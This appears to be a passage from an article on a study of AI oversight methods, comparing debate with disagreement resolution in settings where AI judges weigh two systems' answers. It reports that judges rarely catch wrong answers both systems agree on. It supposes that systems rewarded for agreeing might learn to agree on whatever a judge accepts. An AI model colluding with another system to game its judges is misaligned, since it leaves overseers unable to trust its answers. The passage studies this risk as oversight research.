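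Debate did about as well as choosing between the two systems' answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better, but a user who already knew which system was more reliable on these questions could have done slightly better still by always choosing that system's answer. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21 points for one pair of systems and by 4 for the other.

The judges contributed almost nothing. The systems agreed in about 98% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. When both systems settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge hardly ever noticed. The procedure makes differences between judges matter less mainly because it leaves few disagreements for them to settle.

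When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for one pair of systems, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, while stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. If people follow the same pattern, less able judges would do better with disagreement resolution and more able ones with debate. But the judges were all AI models, and small AI models have been poor substitutes for human judges in other experiments.

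The procedure also relies on the AI systems being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. Unlike debate, it doesn't reward either system for exposing the other's lies. Systems rewarded for agreeing might learn to agree on whatever answer a judge will accept.

An experiment with human judges should therefore include agreed answers that are wrong and record how often people with different amounts of schooling reject them. If graduates catch many of these errors and non-graduates catch few, education still matters under this procedure. If hardly anyone catches them, the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI systems, and choosing better judges would not make the procedure safer.
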